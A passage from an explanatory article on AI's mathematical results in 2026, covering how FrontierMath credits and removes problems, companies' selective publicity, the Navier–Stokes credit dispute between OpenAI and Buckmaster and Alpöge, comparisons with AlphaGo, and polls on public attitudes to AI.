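Deciding whether to credit people or AI was harder. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* quotes a coauthor of the M₂₃ result as saying it would be practically impossible to draw "a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI therefore marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, although Alpöge had begun the announcement by saying that humans had found it. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when the only choices are human and AI, so a solution could move from the human count to the AI count even if no one had learned anything new about it.

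Epoch AI graded the problems in advance but still had second thoughts about some of them. In March 2026 it removed a problem that had an AI solution, because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing on its own. In July it also removed the problem that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved, because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. Yet it had said that it rated problems conservatively because it would be disappointing to downgrade one after somebody solved it. It removed other problems, including the pilot's example of a breakthrough, for faults in the programs that check solutions. The changes may all have been reasonable, and a public log lets other people judge them, but nobody can tell whether Epoch AI would have removed the two solved problems if machines had failed on them.

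The benchmark also leaves out most of mathematics, because a computer program must be able to check each answer. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik pointed out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could qualify but a proof could not. The most famous AI result of 2026, a proof of the hypothesis, therefore could not have counted. Romik also expected AI breakthroughs over the next year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects, but the proof was not short, and it was not a counterexample or a rare object. Litt thought it would be much easier to understand in retrospect what the benchmark showed about AI.

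### Which successes companies publish

Wood warned that the unit distance result does not show how often AI had wrongly claimed to have a proof. OpenAI found the disproof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say in its announcement how many it had tried. In August the company presented its ten new results as "a selection". Companies have a reason to publicise their best results, and Quanta Magazine described the solved Erdős problems as, in effect, a series of "PR coups". Twenty-five Fields Medal winners declared in September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark was harming the subject.

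Some research teams report how many problems they tried. In May a Google DeepMind team said its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. But many Erdős problems had attracted little attention before AI, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a harder set. Bloom chose its 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August. Each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and it had to write its proof in Lean.

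Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

The Lean requirement may make the models look weaker than they are. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove an advanced theorem that the paper could cite.

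### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The announcement of 8 September 2026 led to a dispute about credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, his former student, had prepared the way by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved motions into one that breaks down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had done this by 2023 for a version of the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the prize problem requires a smooth force, and the force they needed was not smooth.

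Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge then worked privately on the Euler equations with a smooth force. They used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by 22 August they had a proof verified in Lean. They planned to spend more time making it readable, but news of their progress leaked. They published just before midnight on 7 September, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours later.

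OpenAI said that it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and that no specific user data had been accessed. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It recognised that they were the first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

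Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. He said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He was also suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI's account offers an innocent explanation for the shared approach. The official prize problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth force, and the company said it gave different versions to different groups of agents. This doesn't show what the model learned in training. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer assurance that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way. That could be true even if older data influenced it, and outsiders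 can't check either statement without access to the training records.

The importance of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work is much less disputed. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed the last step themselves, so their work does not make OpenAI's result trivial, but it does make that result weaker evidence that a model can develop a whole new approach.

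Mathematicians may disagree about whether the problem is really solved. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof settles the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force. Some may feel that the system found a loophole.

Journalists emphasised different parts of the story. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* called the problem "a holy grail of math". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asked whether researchers could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had first described its result on a press call without publishing the proof, whereas anyone could check Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean files.

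Models can also leave earlier researchers without credit simply by not citing them. Wood noted that the unit distance paper did not cite closely related work. In the October round of First Proof, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. They found them in seven solutions from ProofCouncil, which adds other software to the same model.

### AlphaGo and the results of 2026

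AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was much easier for the public to follow than a mathematical proof, which most people can understand only through experts. The match had a famous human opponent, five games within a week and a simple score. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced that it would spend a trillion won, about $860 million, on AI research over five years.

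Changes in the press's view of AI are harder to measure. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and remained more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI had grown. These trends began before AlphaGo's match, so they do not show how the match affected coverage. A fair comparison with 2026 would need the same measurements for the weeks before and after each event.

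Experts in Go and mathematics felt the effects more directly than the public did. djbinder considered the Go players' experience perhaps the closest precedent for the mathematicians' shock, but pointed out that Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep playing each other however strong the machines become. Mathematicians cannot be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved.

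Mathematicians have reacted differently depending on what they want from mathematics. Alon, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, still enjoys it. He compared himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and has no use for a machine that plays better.

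Some journalists explain new results to non-mathematicians by comparing them with what AI could do a few years earlier. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* cited a 2021 test on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60% and OpenAI's model scored 55%. The article called mathematics the easiest way to understand how far AI had advanced. Such comparisons are a good way to show how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but they cannot show how fast it is improving at anything else.

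### What the polls measure

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

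These figures measure opinions about AI in general, so they do not show whether any particular milestone changed those opinions. Respondents may have been thinking about chatbots, their jobs or new data centres. The AP-NORC poll came out two days after OpenAI released its October manuscripts, probably too soon for the release to have affected many answers.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before the October release, so it cannot explain the result. The period probably included OpenAI's ten results in August and the Navier–Stokes proof in September. But the survey does not separate the effects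 of these events from each other or from respondents' own use of AI, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

An ordinary national poll could easily miss the effect of a milestone. Suppose one adult in ten hears about a famous proof and a fifth of those people become more worried about AI. The national figure would rise by only two percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about three points for a poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters would be more likely to detect the effect if they interviewed the same people before and after the announcement and asked whether they had heard about it.
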